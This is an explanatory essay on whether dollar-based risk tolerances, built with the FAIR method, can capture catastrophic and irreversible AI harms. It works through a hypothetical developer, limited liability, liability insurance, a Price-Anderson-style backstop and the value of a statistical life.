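# Whether a Risk Appetite Stated in Dollars Can Represent Catastrophic and Irreversible AI Harms

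## Risk appetite stated in dollars, and the AI harms that test it

A risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Boards have usually expressed theirs in words or as colours on a chart. In cybersecurity, a growing number of companies state it as a sum of money and a probability, such as a 1% chance of losing more than $2 billion in any year, and some now do the same for artificial intelligence. The best-known method behind such figures is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which measures cyber risk in money by multiplying how often losses occur by how large they are.

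FAIR was developed around stolen records, ransomware and website outages. AI developers and their regulators also worry about much larger harms, such as a model-assisted attack that kills thousands of people or an event from which humanity never recovers. Whether a dollar limit can represent those harms depends on whose losses a company counts, what price it puts on a death, where it gets its probabilities, and which figure it applies the limit to.

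### Appetite, tolerance and capacity

Standards bodies use the terms "risk appetite" and "risk tolerance" differently. A 2009 guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined appetite as the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to pursue or retain, and tolerance as its readiness to bear the risk that remains after treatment. ISO's current risk vocabulary, *Risk management* (2022), replaced that guide.

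The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws a more practical line between risk appetite and risk tolerance in a series of reports that it revised in December 2025. One of them, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), treats appetite as broad guidance from the most senior leaders and tolerance as the specific application of that guidance. Its sample appetite statement for a global retailer reads, in part, "service disruptions must be minimized for any customer-facing websites". The matching tolerance lets regional managers permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. In the year of records that the report reviews, the retailer had four outages, the longest lasting three hours and the widest reaching 4.5% of customers, so it stayed within the tolerance.

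Capacity for loss is different from risk appetite. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, from an industry consortium that publishes its own version of FAIR, defines capacity as the damage an organisation can take and still remain solvent. Capacity depends on the balance sheet, and management may set its risk appetite far below it.

NIST's division is more useful for limits in money. In NIST's usage, appetite is the general willingness to take risk, tolerance is the measurable limit on a particular risk, and capacity is what the organisation could lose and still survive. Strictly, a "dollar risk appetite" is an appetite that a dollar tolerance makes measurable.

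The retailer's limit is in hours and customers, and most of NIST's other samples also avoid money. But in the lead report of the series, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) encourage organisations to quantify risk "in financial terms wherever feasible". They prefer quantitative methods, but concede that some contexts do not allow them and accept that an analyst may express consequences in technical or human terms. The FAIR Institute, the membership body that promotes the method, had asked NIST to include the sentence on financial terms in a comment letter, *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* (2025), and the final report uses it almost word for word.

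### How FAIR arrives at a figure

An analysis begins with a scenario. The FAIR Institute's *Cyber Risk Scenario Taxonomy* (2025) requires the scenario to name the threat actor and method, the asset at risk, the effect, and the period in which it might occur. "Cloud risk" and "AI risk" do not qualify as scenarios, because nobody can count occurrences of either.

The analyst then estimates loss event frequency, meaning how often the scenario will cause a loss in a given period. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) lets the analyst estimate it directly or build it from two parts:

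loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

Threat event frequency is how often someone or something acts in a way that could cause the loss. Susceptibility is the probability that the action succeeds, which depends on whether the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences. An event expected once in 20 years has a yearly probability of about 5%.

Loss magnitude is the size of the loss when the event occurs. FAIR sorts it into lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, reputation damage, and lost competitive advantage. Some of these losses follow directly from the event, but others arise only if customers, regulators or investors react, so the analyst estimates the probability of that reaction separately.

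A hospital example from the NIST series shows how likelihood and cost combine into a dollar exposure. A health system holds about 12,000 records. A ransomware attack would cost some $1.3 million if it destroyed the data and $2.5 million if it disclosed them. The analysts put the chance that a known criminal group targets the system at 70%, and the chance that the attack succeeds at 30%. Together these give a 21% chance of a successful attack and an exposure of $273,000 to $525,000, not counting lawsuits or loss of patients' trust.

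Single numbers like these are more precise than anyone's knowledge, so FAIR analysts work with ranges. The Open Group asks for a range that the analyst believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance of a miss at either end. Without practice, people tend to make their ranges too narrow. The standard remedy is to begin with an absurdly wide range, narrow it, and then test it with an imaginary bet. The analyst chooses between winning $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times in ten. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it until the two bets look equally good.

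Experts can also supply a best case, a worst case and a most likely value. Quinn and colleagues use the example of a phishing attack that might cost $35,000 at best, $80,000 at worst and most probably $50,000. They give the most likely figure four times the weight of each of the others, which produces an estimate of (35,000 + 4 × 50,000 + 80,000) ÷ 6 = $52,500.

A computer then combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, which is repeated random sampling. For each of thousands of simulated years, it draws a number of loss events from the frequency range, draws a size for each event from the magnitude range, and adds up the losses. Most years have little or no loss, some have large losses, and a very few have very large losses.

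The loss exceedance curve plots the results of those simulated years. The horizontal axis shows sums of money, and the vertical axis shows the yearly chance of losing more than each sum. The curve starts high on the left, because small losses are likely, and falls towards the right. NIST's sample curve shows an organisation with roughly a 38% chance each year of losing $5 million or more. A dollar tolerance is a single point on the same graph, and the company is within its limit if the curve passes below that point.

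A board still has to decide where to put the point, and *From Measurement to Management* (Freund, 2024) offers a procedure. Freund, who co-wrote the standard FAIR textbook and is chief risk officer of a firm that sells risk software, suggests that directors look at a list of small fractions of revenue, see from the curve how likely a loss of each size is, and choose one. He admits that the choice rests largely on their emotional response to the figures. His example company has revenue of $4.49 billion and chooses a tenth of one percent, which he rounds up to $5 million. Its average yearly loss is $8.56 million, which is $3.56 million over the limit. The company can spend more on security until the excess disappears. It can also buy insurance for losses between $5 million and $50 million, and set capital aside for anything the insurer will not pay.

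Freund concludes that a company unwilling to pay for better security chose the wrong threshold and should pick a new one. Quinn and colleagues likewise allow managers to revisit a tolerance they cannot meet. A dollar limit therefore constrains the company only as long as the board is unwilling to raise it. But the method requires someone to raise the limit where auditors and directors can see the change.

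### The case for money

The strongest argument for FAIR is that the rating scales it replaces are weak. Many companies still rate risks as red, yellow or green, or from one to five. The Open Group lists several problems with these scales. "Severe" means different things to different people. If level one covers probabilities of 1–20% and level two covers 21–40%, an estimate of 15–35% fits neither. And a five is not five times as bad as a one, so multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score, as risk registers often do, produces a meaningless number.

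Money also lets a company compare unlike things. Enterprise risk managers already measure market, credit and operational risk in financial terms, as the FAIR Institute noted in its letter to NIST. If cyber risk is stated in the same unit, a company can weigh it against those risks when setting budgets. A new control has a cost and an expected saving, and a director with no technical training can see which is larger. The FAIR Institute's *AI Is Rewriting Cyber Risk* (2026) describes a summit of FAIR users in London in June 2026, where one panelist said that boards do not know what to do with a colour: "If you express it in pounds, euros, or dollars, the conversation changes." This is a practitioner's impression, offered to an audience that was already persuaded, but it fits the argument because a company cannot subtract one colour rating from another.

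People can also detect when a numerical limit is wrong. The analyst writes down each assumption and its source, so a colleague who disagrees can find the input they dispute, run the analysis both ways, and see whether the result changes. Over the years, the company can compare its forecasts with its losses. That comparison is much less useful for a rating of "medium", because almost any outcome is consistent with it.

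In its standards for the method, the Open Group acknowledges that a low figure can mislead. It has analysts mark a risk as "fragile" if it is low only because of a single control, and as "unstable" if it is low only because few people have yet tried to cause the loss. These labels accompany the figure but do not affect it. The "unstable" label would fit many AI risks, where the main protection so far may be that capable attackers have not yet tried.

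### FAIR-AIR, the version for generative AI

The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* applies the same machinery to generative AI under the name FAIR-AIR. It has five steps: recognise where the risk comes from, identify scenarios, quantify them with FAIR, find the main drivers and treat them, and decide between options. It covers five sources of risk:

- "shadow" generative AI, which staff use without the company's approval
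- creating a foundation model of one's own
- hosting on large language models
- managed language models
- active cyber attack

The sample result is a 5% chance that employees will leak sensitive company information through a language model in the next year, at a cost of $5 million.

This is sensible for a bank or retailer adopting AI, because the scenarios are concrete, the losses are the company's own, and security teams have some experience of similar leaks. The playbook openly states its commercial purpose as "to meet the business needs, not create additional obstacles to AI deployment". A later extension to AI from outside suppliers, in the FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier*, is meant to let security chiefs approve vendors with a clear view of the "price tag". NIST's playbook for AI risk management is less specific about units. It recommends that organisations document how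 they arrived at their tolerance for AI risk and give closer oversight to systems where that tolerance is low.

The playbook focuses on the organisation's own losses, and it treats even the developer of a foundation model as a business with something to lose. Mass death among outsiders is not one of its five headings. The Open Group also tells analysts, when scoping an analysis, to select reasonable, probable scenarios and avoid "the speculative, highly improbable ones". Two analysts who introduced FAIR for AI at the software company Dropbox similarly advised analysing probable causes of harm and leaving aside merely potential ones. This saves time when the risk is lost laptops, but it could remove a catastrophe with a yearly chance of one in a thousand from the analysis before anyone has estimated its size.

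That exclusion comes more from habit than from any limit in the mathematics. The FAIR Institute's standard allows users to measure risk in non-financial terms, such as the probability that a mission fails. The Open Group's version is stricter and requires all losses to be valued in a currency. An analyst could still use FAIR to estimate how often losses occur and measure their size in deaths, but the result would no longer be a risk appetite in dollars.

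### Catastrophic harm and irreversible harm

A harm is catastrophic if it kills many people or does more damage than those affected can absorb by ordinary means. Lawmakers and AI developers have set different numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm. A harm is irreversible if no later spending or effort can undo it.

Catastrophic and irreversible harm often occur together, but either can occur alone. A storm that flattens a port's warehouses and kills nobody may be a catastrophe for the region, but ten years of money and labour can restore the port. The death of one worker is irreversible but, by any of the usual thresholds, not catastrophic. If a thief copies the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system) and posts them online, nobody can undo the release, even though it may not have hurt anyone yet. Human extinction would be both catastrophic and irreversible.

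Catastrophic size and irreversibility also strain different parts of the method. Size makes estimation difficult because the analyst has to work at the far right of the loss exceedance curve, where there are few past events to learn from and a small error in a probability changes the expected loss by a large amount. Irreversibility is a problem for the dollar as a unit, because replacement costs, response costs and insurance all rest on the assumption that payment more or less repairs the harm. Quoting losses per year, which Freund describes as spreading a loss over the time until the event is due, rests on the same assumption. A company can spread the loss from a data breach this way because it will still be trading afterwards.

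The difficulty is partly visible in NIST's guidance, where Quinn and colleagues illustrate an appetite for innovation with the proviso that it should not come "at the cost of life, safety, compliance with laws/regulations, or reputation". The proviso treats loss of life as a limit and gives it no dollar value. But reputation is on the same list, and FAIR routinely puts a dollar value on reputation, so the passage is weak support for a rule that some harms can't be traded for gains.

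### An example developer and its outage

A hypothetical AI developer has $50 billion of equity, the value left for shareholders after its debts are paid. Equity is a rough measure of how much the developer can lose. Its board accepts at most a 1% chance per year of losing more than $2 billion, or 4% of equity. The developer faces three scenarios, whose probabilities are illustrative, not forecasts.

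| Scenario | Yearly probability | Harm if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of the developer's service | 10% | $300 million |
| Attack using its model | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 deaths and $40 billion of damage |
| Human extinction | 1 in 100,000 | The death of everyone |

FAIR is designed for losses like the outage. Suppose the engineers expect a serious failure every two years and think their backup systems have an 80% chance of containing it. Threat event frequency is then 0.5 a year and susceptibility is 20%, and multiplying them gives the 10% in the table. If a long outage costs $200 million in lost sales, $70 million in refunds and penalties to customers, and $30 million in emergency work, the total loss is $300 million.

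With only these two numbers, the loss exceedance curve is a single step. The developer has a 10% chance of losing more than any given amount below $300 million, and no chance of losing more than $300 million. The board's limit concerns losses above $2 billion, so the outage does not breach it. The developer would need seven such outages in one year to lose more than $2 billion.

A careful analyst would replace the $300 million with a range. Suppose the 90% range is $150 million to $600 million, with a median of $300 million, and losses follow a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer tail toward large losses. With at most one outage a year, losses would exceed $150 million in about 9.5% of simulated years, $300 million in 5%, and $600 million in 0.5%. They would exceed $2 billion in roughly one year in three million, far less often than the one in a hundred the board allows.

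The verdict would also hold if the experts were much less certain. If their 90% range ran from $30 million to $3 billion, the chance of losing more than $2 billion would rise to about 0.9% a year, still just inside the limit. The analyst can tell the board how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the verdict, which a colour-coded chart can't show.

The developer can use the same figures to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk. An outage that has a 10% chance of happening each year and would cost $300 million costs the developer an average of $30 million a year. A second data centre that halved the chance would save $15 million a year on average, so it is worth buying at $10 million a year and probably not at $25 million, unless the directors would pay extra to avoid a large loss. The developer could also insure part of the loss.

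One outage in ten years is little evidence, so the developer would need a long time to learn from its own experience that the true chance was 15%. But it can also use evidence from cloud providers and other online services, whose failures are frequent and mostly public. When the outage happens, the engineers restore the service, the company refunds its customers, and shareholders lose 0.6% of their equity.

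## Whose losses are counted: the company's or everyone's

When the example developer's service goes down, the developer bears most of the cost. In an attack using its model, the data centres would keep running, and most of the dead would be people with no connection to the company. How much of the victims' loss a FAIR analysis counts depends on what action they, or authorities acting for them, later take against the developer.

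### Primary and secondary loss

FAIR analysts sort a company's losses by what causes them. Primary loss comes from the event itself and from the company's own response, such as investigating a breach or replacing a server. Secondary loss comes from the reactions of outsiders, including fines, lawsuits and lost customers. In *Primary vs. Secondary Loss in FAIR™ Analysis*, the FAIR Institute asks of both, "How much money might we lose each time this loss event occurs?" "We" means the organisation that owns the asset at risk. Everyone else is a "secondary stakeholder", and when the organisation is a government agency, that includes its constituents.

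Suppose thieves steal an encrypted database of personal records. If they don't have the key, outsiders will probably not react, and the secondary loss is close to zero. If they have it, regulators may fine the company and customers may expect it to pay for credit monitoring. The calculation doesn't count the customers' own losses, which affect the result only if they cause customers to react.

In *Second Thoughts on Secondary Loss in FAIR*, Osama Salah, who chairs the method's user group in the United Arab Emirates, quotes a blunter version from Open Group guidance. Under that guidance, outsiders who begin acting against a company's assets are "most accurately viewed as 'secondary threats'". This is accurate for a treasurer, since a lawsuit takes money just as theft does. But in the case of the attack, it classifies bereaved families who sue as a threat to the developer. A law that stopped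 them from suing would reduce the developer's measured risk without preventing any deaths.

An analyst could avoid this result by naming the public as the primary stakeholder. The arithmetic would be the same, but the board's $2 billion limit would no longer be suitable, because the directors chose it with the developer's own balance sheet in mind. They would need a separate limit for other people's losses. California's legislators faced a similar choice when they defined catastrophic AI risk, and they decided not to count a fall in the value of equity as property damage.

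### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

Even if every victim sued and won, the shareholders could lose no more than the value of the company, because limited liability prevents creditors from taking shareholders' houses or savings to pay the company's debts. If the victims' total claims exceed the company's assets, part of what they are owed goes unpaid.

The economist Steven Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that brings a liability of $30,000. He gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Because the utility cannot lose more than $100 million, it may build a plant that it should not build, and may then spend too little on safety.

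Shavell later put the problem in a compact form in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Let x be the cost of the care that someone takes, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, h the harm, and y the person's assets. Society is best off if the person chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × h

A person who must pay for all harm caused, but can pay no more than y, will instead minimise

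x + p(x) × min(y, h)

If a person's assets (y) are smaller than the harm they could cause (h), an extra dollar spent on care saves them less than it saves everyone combined, so they spend too little on care. The shortfall grows as their assets shrink.

### The example developer's losses under the cap

The developer's equity is $50 billion, which is the most its shareholders can lose. The attack would do $40 billion of physical damage, so compensation of more than $1 million for each of the 10,000 deaths would exhaust the equity, as would extinction.

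| Scenario | Yearly probability | Loss to the developer | Expected yearly loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 10% | $300 million | $30 million |
| Attack using its model | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Human extinction | 1 in 100,000 | $50 billion | $0.5 million |

Extinction, the worst outcome, ranks last, with about 0.6% of the total. Halving its probability would be worth $250,000 a year to the developer, while halving the probability of an outage would be worth $15 million, or 60 times as much.

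The cap also distorts decisions about safeguards against the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that courts would award victims $150 billion. A safeguard that halved the chance of the attack would then save $75 million a year in expected harm, but the developer would save only $25 million of that. If the safeguard cost $40 million a year, it would benefit society overall but lose the shareholders money. A measure that kept the death toll at 10,000 instead of 100,000 would save the shareholders nothing, because either toll would bankrupt the company. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who writes about AI liability, similarly argues in Noema magazine that additional harm beyond bankruptcy is irrelevant to a company's financial interests.

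A risk officer who ranked safety projects by expected savings to the company would put those that reduce the risk of extinction last, because the figure in the table counts only the company's losses. It excludes the value directors place on their own survival, though most would presumably pay far more than $250,000 a year to make extinction half as likely. It also excludes the damage a large attack would do to other businesses that many shareholders own.

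The true cap may be lower than $50 billion. Shavell points out that owners can shield assets from liability, and a developer might do so by releasing its models through a thinly funded subsidiary.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a prospectus on October 26, 2026, ahead of its first public sale of shares. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover risks. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026), the company writes that people inside and outside it have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

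Because a prospectus is addressed to investors, Anthropic presents these dangers as things that could hurt its reputation, finances and results. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects to this framing in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026). He notes that the company even lists its own candour as a risk, since litigants could use its public warnings against it. Chakravorti wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harms to everyone else. Delaware law already requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects.

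The omission is weak evidence about how Anthropic manages risk internally, because a prospectus is written to warn potential investors. It is better evidence of what happens to public harm when a company describes it as business risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or withhold a model if tests show it needs more work, and that doing so could weaken its competitive position. The prospectus therefore treats both a catastrophe and a precaution against one as threats to the business.

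Anthropic also says that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", in a passage quoted by Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Nolan quotes the company as adding that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic incident. Insurers have already failed to cover all of a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

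Anthropic could pay victims more than the example developer could. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's funds on hand at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. In a bankruptcy, suppliers might therefore compete with injured people for whatever was left.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The most direct remedy is to make developers pay for catastrophic risk before the catastrophe. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current US law is poorly suited to this, because victims usually have to prove negligence and courts can rarely award punitive damages. He would make developers strictly liable, whether or not anyone can show that they were careless. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also proposes a new kind of punitive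 damages. When a system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, the court would add a sum for the uninsurable risk that the developer took at the same time.

In the example, the developer could not pay $100 billion of the assumed $150 billion in awards. At a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, that shortfall has an expected cost of $100 million a year. Suppose that near misses, such as a similar plot that police stop after some minor damage, happen once in 100 years. Punitive damages of $10 billion for each near miss would then cost the developer the missing $100 million a year on average. Its yearly chance of losing more than $2 billion would rise from about 0.1% to about 1.1%, just over the board's limit. A dollar limit can therefore reflect harm to the public if the law first makes the company liable for that harm in amounts it can pay.

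The result depends heavily on how common the near misses are. If they were only as common as the attack, the damages would have to be $100 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil accepts that his scheme can deter large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely incidents. He also grants that developers might suppress the warning incidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. To discourage this, he would base the damages on how closely the smaller harm is linked to the uninsurable one. But a court would then have to estimate both that link and the probability of a disaster that had not happened.

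The scheme works even less well for extinction. If a court valued extinction at only $100 trillion, roughly one year of the world's economic output, its expected cost would be $1 billion a year. With one relevant near miss per century, the developer would have to pay $100 billion for each one, or twice its equity.

Strict liability also has a drawback in Shavell's 1986 analysis, which is that it gives a company a weaker incentive to take care than a negligence rule does. Care only makes a payment less likely under strict liability, whereas proper care removes liability altogether under negligence. A company may therefore take proper care under a negligence rule even if its assets are somewhat smaller than the harm it could cause. But this works only if courts know what proper care is, and for a new kind of AI system they may not. A negligence rule also does little to stop an activity that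 is too dangerous even when done carefully, since a careful company pays nothing. Strict liability is therefore the better choice if the main question is whether to release a model at all.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung expect less from the courts and see tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

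### Compulsory insurance

A company that could go bankrupt has little reason to buy full liability insurance. If the example developer insured itself for $150 billion against the attack, a fair premium would be $150 million a year. Two-thirds of that would pay for harm that the shareholders would otherwise leave to the victims. In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about its average return buys no cover, so a government that wants developers to be insured has to require it.

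Shavell's 2005 article gives an example of how compulsory insurance helps. Someone with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000. If they must buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the true expected harm of $10,000. The requirement can also improve safety, because cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves an uninsured person $100 in expected payments but lowers an insured person's premium by $500.

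That second benefit disappears if the insurer cannot observe how careful its customer is. The premium then stays the same whatever the customer does, and insurance weakens the incentive to take care. Shavell finds that requiring a minimum level of assets may be better in that case. But an asset requirement can shut out small companies whose work would do more good than harm, and no AI developer could hold enough to cover extinction.

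An insurer could observe some of an AI developer's precautions more easily than others. Shavell writes that an insurer can cheaply check a nuclear plant's safety devices but may be unable to judge its operators' training. An AI insurer could likewise confirm that a developer encrypts its model weights and has hired outside testers, but would find it much harder to tell whether staff take a worrying test result seriously when a release is due. At Harvard College in February 2026, Weil outlined a version of his framework in which required insurance rises with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. This would concentrate the requirement on the riskiest developers, whom insurers may be least willing to cover.

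### Insurers as private overseers

Some advocates of AI insurance hope that insurers will act as private regulators by inspecting their customers and charging careless ones more. Companies that insured steam boilers in the nineteenth century set a precedent by employing engineers to inspect them. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that cyber insurers learned to price risk but not to get customers to reduce it. He proposes a federal database of AI incidents. This would help insurers assess common failures, but it would be much less useful for assessing a disaster that has never happened.

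Insurers have mostly been moving away from AI risk. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, prepared three exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy, as Jergler (2026) explains in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The second removes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work. The attack scenario involves bodily injury and property damage, so the first and third exclusions would remove cover where outsiders most need it.

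Phillips (2026) reports in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all have put them into use. A lawyer Jergler interviewed in July expected the filings to lead to adoption soon, but said nobody would know how widespread adoption was until policies came up for renewal. Other insurers do not mention AI in their policies, and Phillips complains that this leaves insurers and policyholders unsure what is covered.

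In 2025 the Canadian startup Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the United States, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits, an approach close to what supporters of private oversight want. These products cover commercial failures such as a chatbot's bad advice. They give insurers practice in assessing AI systems, but they would not cover the $100 billion that the example developer would be unable to pay.

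### A government backstop

Nuclear power had a similar insurance problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would not fully cover the worst reactor accidents, and utilities were reluctant to build without that coverage. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Under the act, insurers provided $60 million for each accident, the government promised another $500 million, and nobody in the industry owed anything beyond that total.

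Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with an industry pool. The owner of a reactor site now buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all US power reactors share the excess, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The two layers together cover roughly $16 billion. Above that, Congress has committed to consider what further help to give. No accident has yet drawn on the pool, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers only about $70 million.

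A pool has an advantage for AI because it gives each developer a financial interest in the others' safety. Suppose five developers agreed to share equally the $40 billion of physical damage from an attack, whichever of them had built the model. Each would owe $8 billion. If each model carried the same 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of such an attack, every developer would face a 1-in-200 chance each year of owing that amount.

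The cap on liability has the opposite effect. If a law limited the example developer's liability to $16 billion, its expected yearly loss from the attack would fall from $50 million to $16 million, less than the $30 million expected from the outage. Victims would be more certain of some payment, but the developer would have less reason to prevent the attack. The government could correct this by charging the developer a yearly fee based on the risk the government had taken on. Officials would need to estimate that risk to set the fee, and the developer would have an incentive to keep the estimate low.

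### Losses that nobody can claim

All of these repairs depend on somebody making a claim for the losses. After the attack there would still be courts, victims and a government able to compensate them, even if the developer was bankrupt, but extinction would leave no court and no claimant. An insurer could sell extinction cover at any price, because nobody could file a claim. A fee or punitive damages could still make a developer pay in advance, but somebody would have to choose the amount, and no later payout would show whether it was right.

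Some lesser harms would also go unclaimed. Victims of an attack that used a copied model might be unable to prove whose model it was. Chakravorti describes a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on an algorithm, a loss that has no single date and no obvious defendant. In a prospectus passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic warns that widespread AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order". No individual owns public trust or a stable balance of power, so nobody can sue for the full value of either. People who would have been born if not for an extinction have no legal standing.

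A developer can count harm to the public without waiting for a lawsuit. It could keep a second account for losses to everyone else, without capping them at its own equity. For the attack, that account would list $40 billion of damage and 10,000 deaths, and the board would have to assign a dollar value to the deaths before it could apply a dollar limit to the account.

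## Turning deaths into dollars

Governments often have to compare the cost of a safety rule with the deaths it would prevent. Most use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. The example developer's board could use the VSL to price the 10,000 deaths in its second account.

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from some hazard next year, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The VSL is therefore $100 ÷ (1/100,000), or $10 million. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), uses almost the same example and stresses that the result is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The EPA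 has proposed dropping the name, which reminds people of a mugger demanding their money or their life, and instead quoting a price per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million is equivalent to $10 per micro-risk, so changing the unit would not change any total.

### Wage studies and surveys

Economists infer most of these prices from wages. They compare workers with similar education, experience and jobs who face different dangers. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death for an extra $1,000 a year, they price a statistical death at $10 million. Purchases of bicycle helmets and smoke detectors give similar evidence. Wage studies can be inaccurate because workers may not know their true risks, and because the people who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs.

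The alternative is to ask people what they would pay for a hypothetical cut in risk. As the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* explains, American agencies have historically relied on market behaviour and European ones on surveys. A survey can cover risks that nobody buys or sells, such as an AI-assisted attack. But respondents don't have to pay the sum they name, and they often offer much the same amount for a large cut in risk as for a small one.

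The EPA's figure comes from 21 wage studies and five surveys. EPA (2021) fitted a curve to their results, with an average of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars and a standard deviation of $4.7 million. The highest estimate was $19.8 million. The agency adjusts the average for inflation and income but has added no new research since 1997, according to *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future.

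### The figures in use

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026) gives the health department's central figure as $14.1 million. The EPA's older estimate is roughly $11.7 million after adjustment, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026).

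British officials use the term "value of a prevented fatality", and their figures are much lower. The transport department used £1.14 million in 2000 prices, according to a minister's statement to Parliament in Hansard (2002). TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* notes that the underlying method has not changed since 1997. Growth in prices and incomes has since raised the figure to a little over £2 million. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's appraisal manual, instead values a year of life in good health at about £70,000 and gives no figure for a whole life.

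Official prices can also jump. New Zealand's transport agency raised its figure from NZ$5 million to NZ$12.5 million in a single update, while other New Zealand agencies kept much lower ones. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 guidance in a Federal Register notice (2026). A draft of that guidance had proposed using twice the adult figure for children. W. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt University economist whose work underlies much of the EPA's estimate, had told the commission that this approach had "no sound rationale".

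Differences between countries are larger still, because richer people can pay more for safety. The OECD recommends starting values of about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million for rich ones. An analyst who applied these figures literally would value a death at about one-eighth as much if the attack struck a poorer country. The example uses $10 million for everyone.

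### What the EPA changed in 2026

In January 2026, in its economic analysis for a rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses caused by two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. EPA (2026) says the agency's earlier practice gave the public "a false sense of precision". The agency will continue to count emissions in tons, and will resume assigning dollar values when it is confident enough in its modelling.

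The agency's guidance page still recommended the $7.4 million VSL when staff last updated it on January 26, after the turbine rule had taken effect, so the agency had not abolished the VSL or set it at zero. The analysis lists the valuation of deaths among its uncertainties, but most of the problems it describes concern earlier steps, such as estimating how much exposure a ton of emissions causes and how many people die at low concentrations.

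Even so, the change alters the result of the analysis. The EPA estimates that the turbine rule will save operators between $34 million and $87 million over eight years, at a 3% discount rate. It reports the effect on nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, only in tons. It projects an increase of 41 to 88 tons in 2027 and a decrease of 15 to 296 tons by 2032. The dollar total therefore includes the fuel savings but no health effect in either direction. An agency spokesperson told Axios that declining to monetise health "DOES NOT equal not considering" it (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026).

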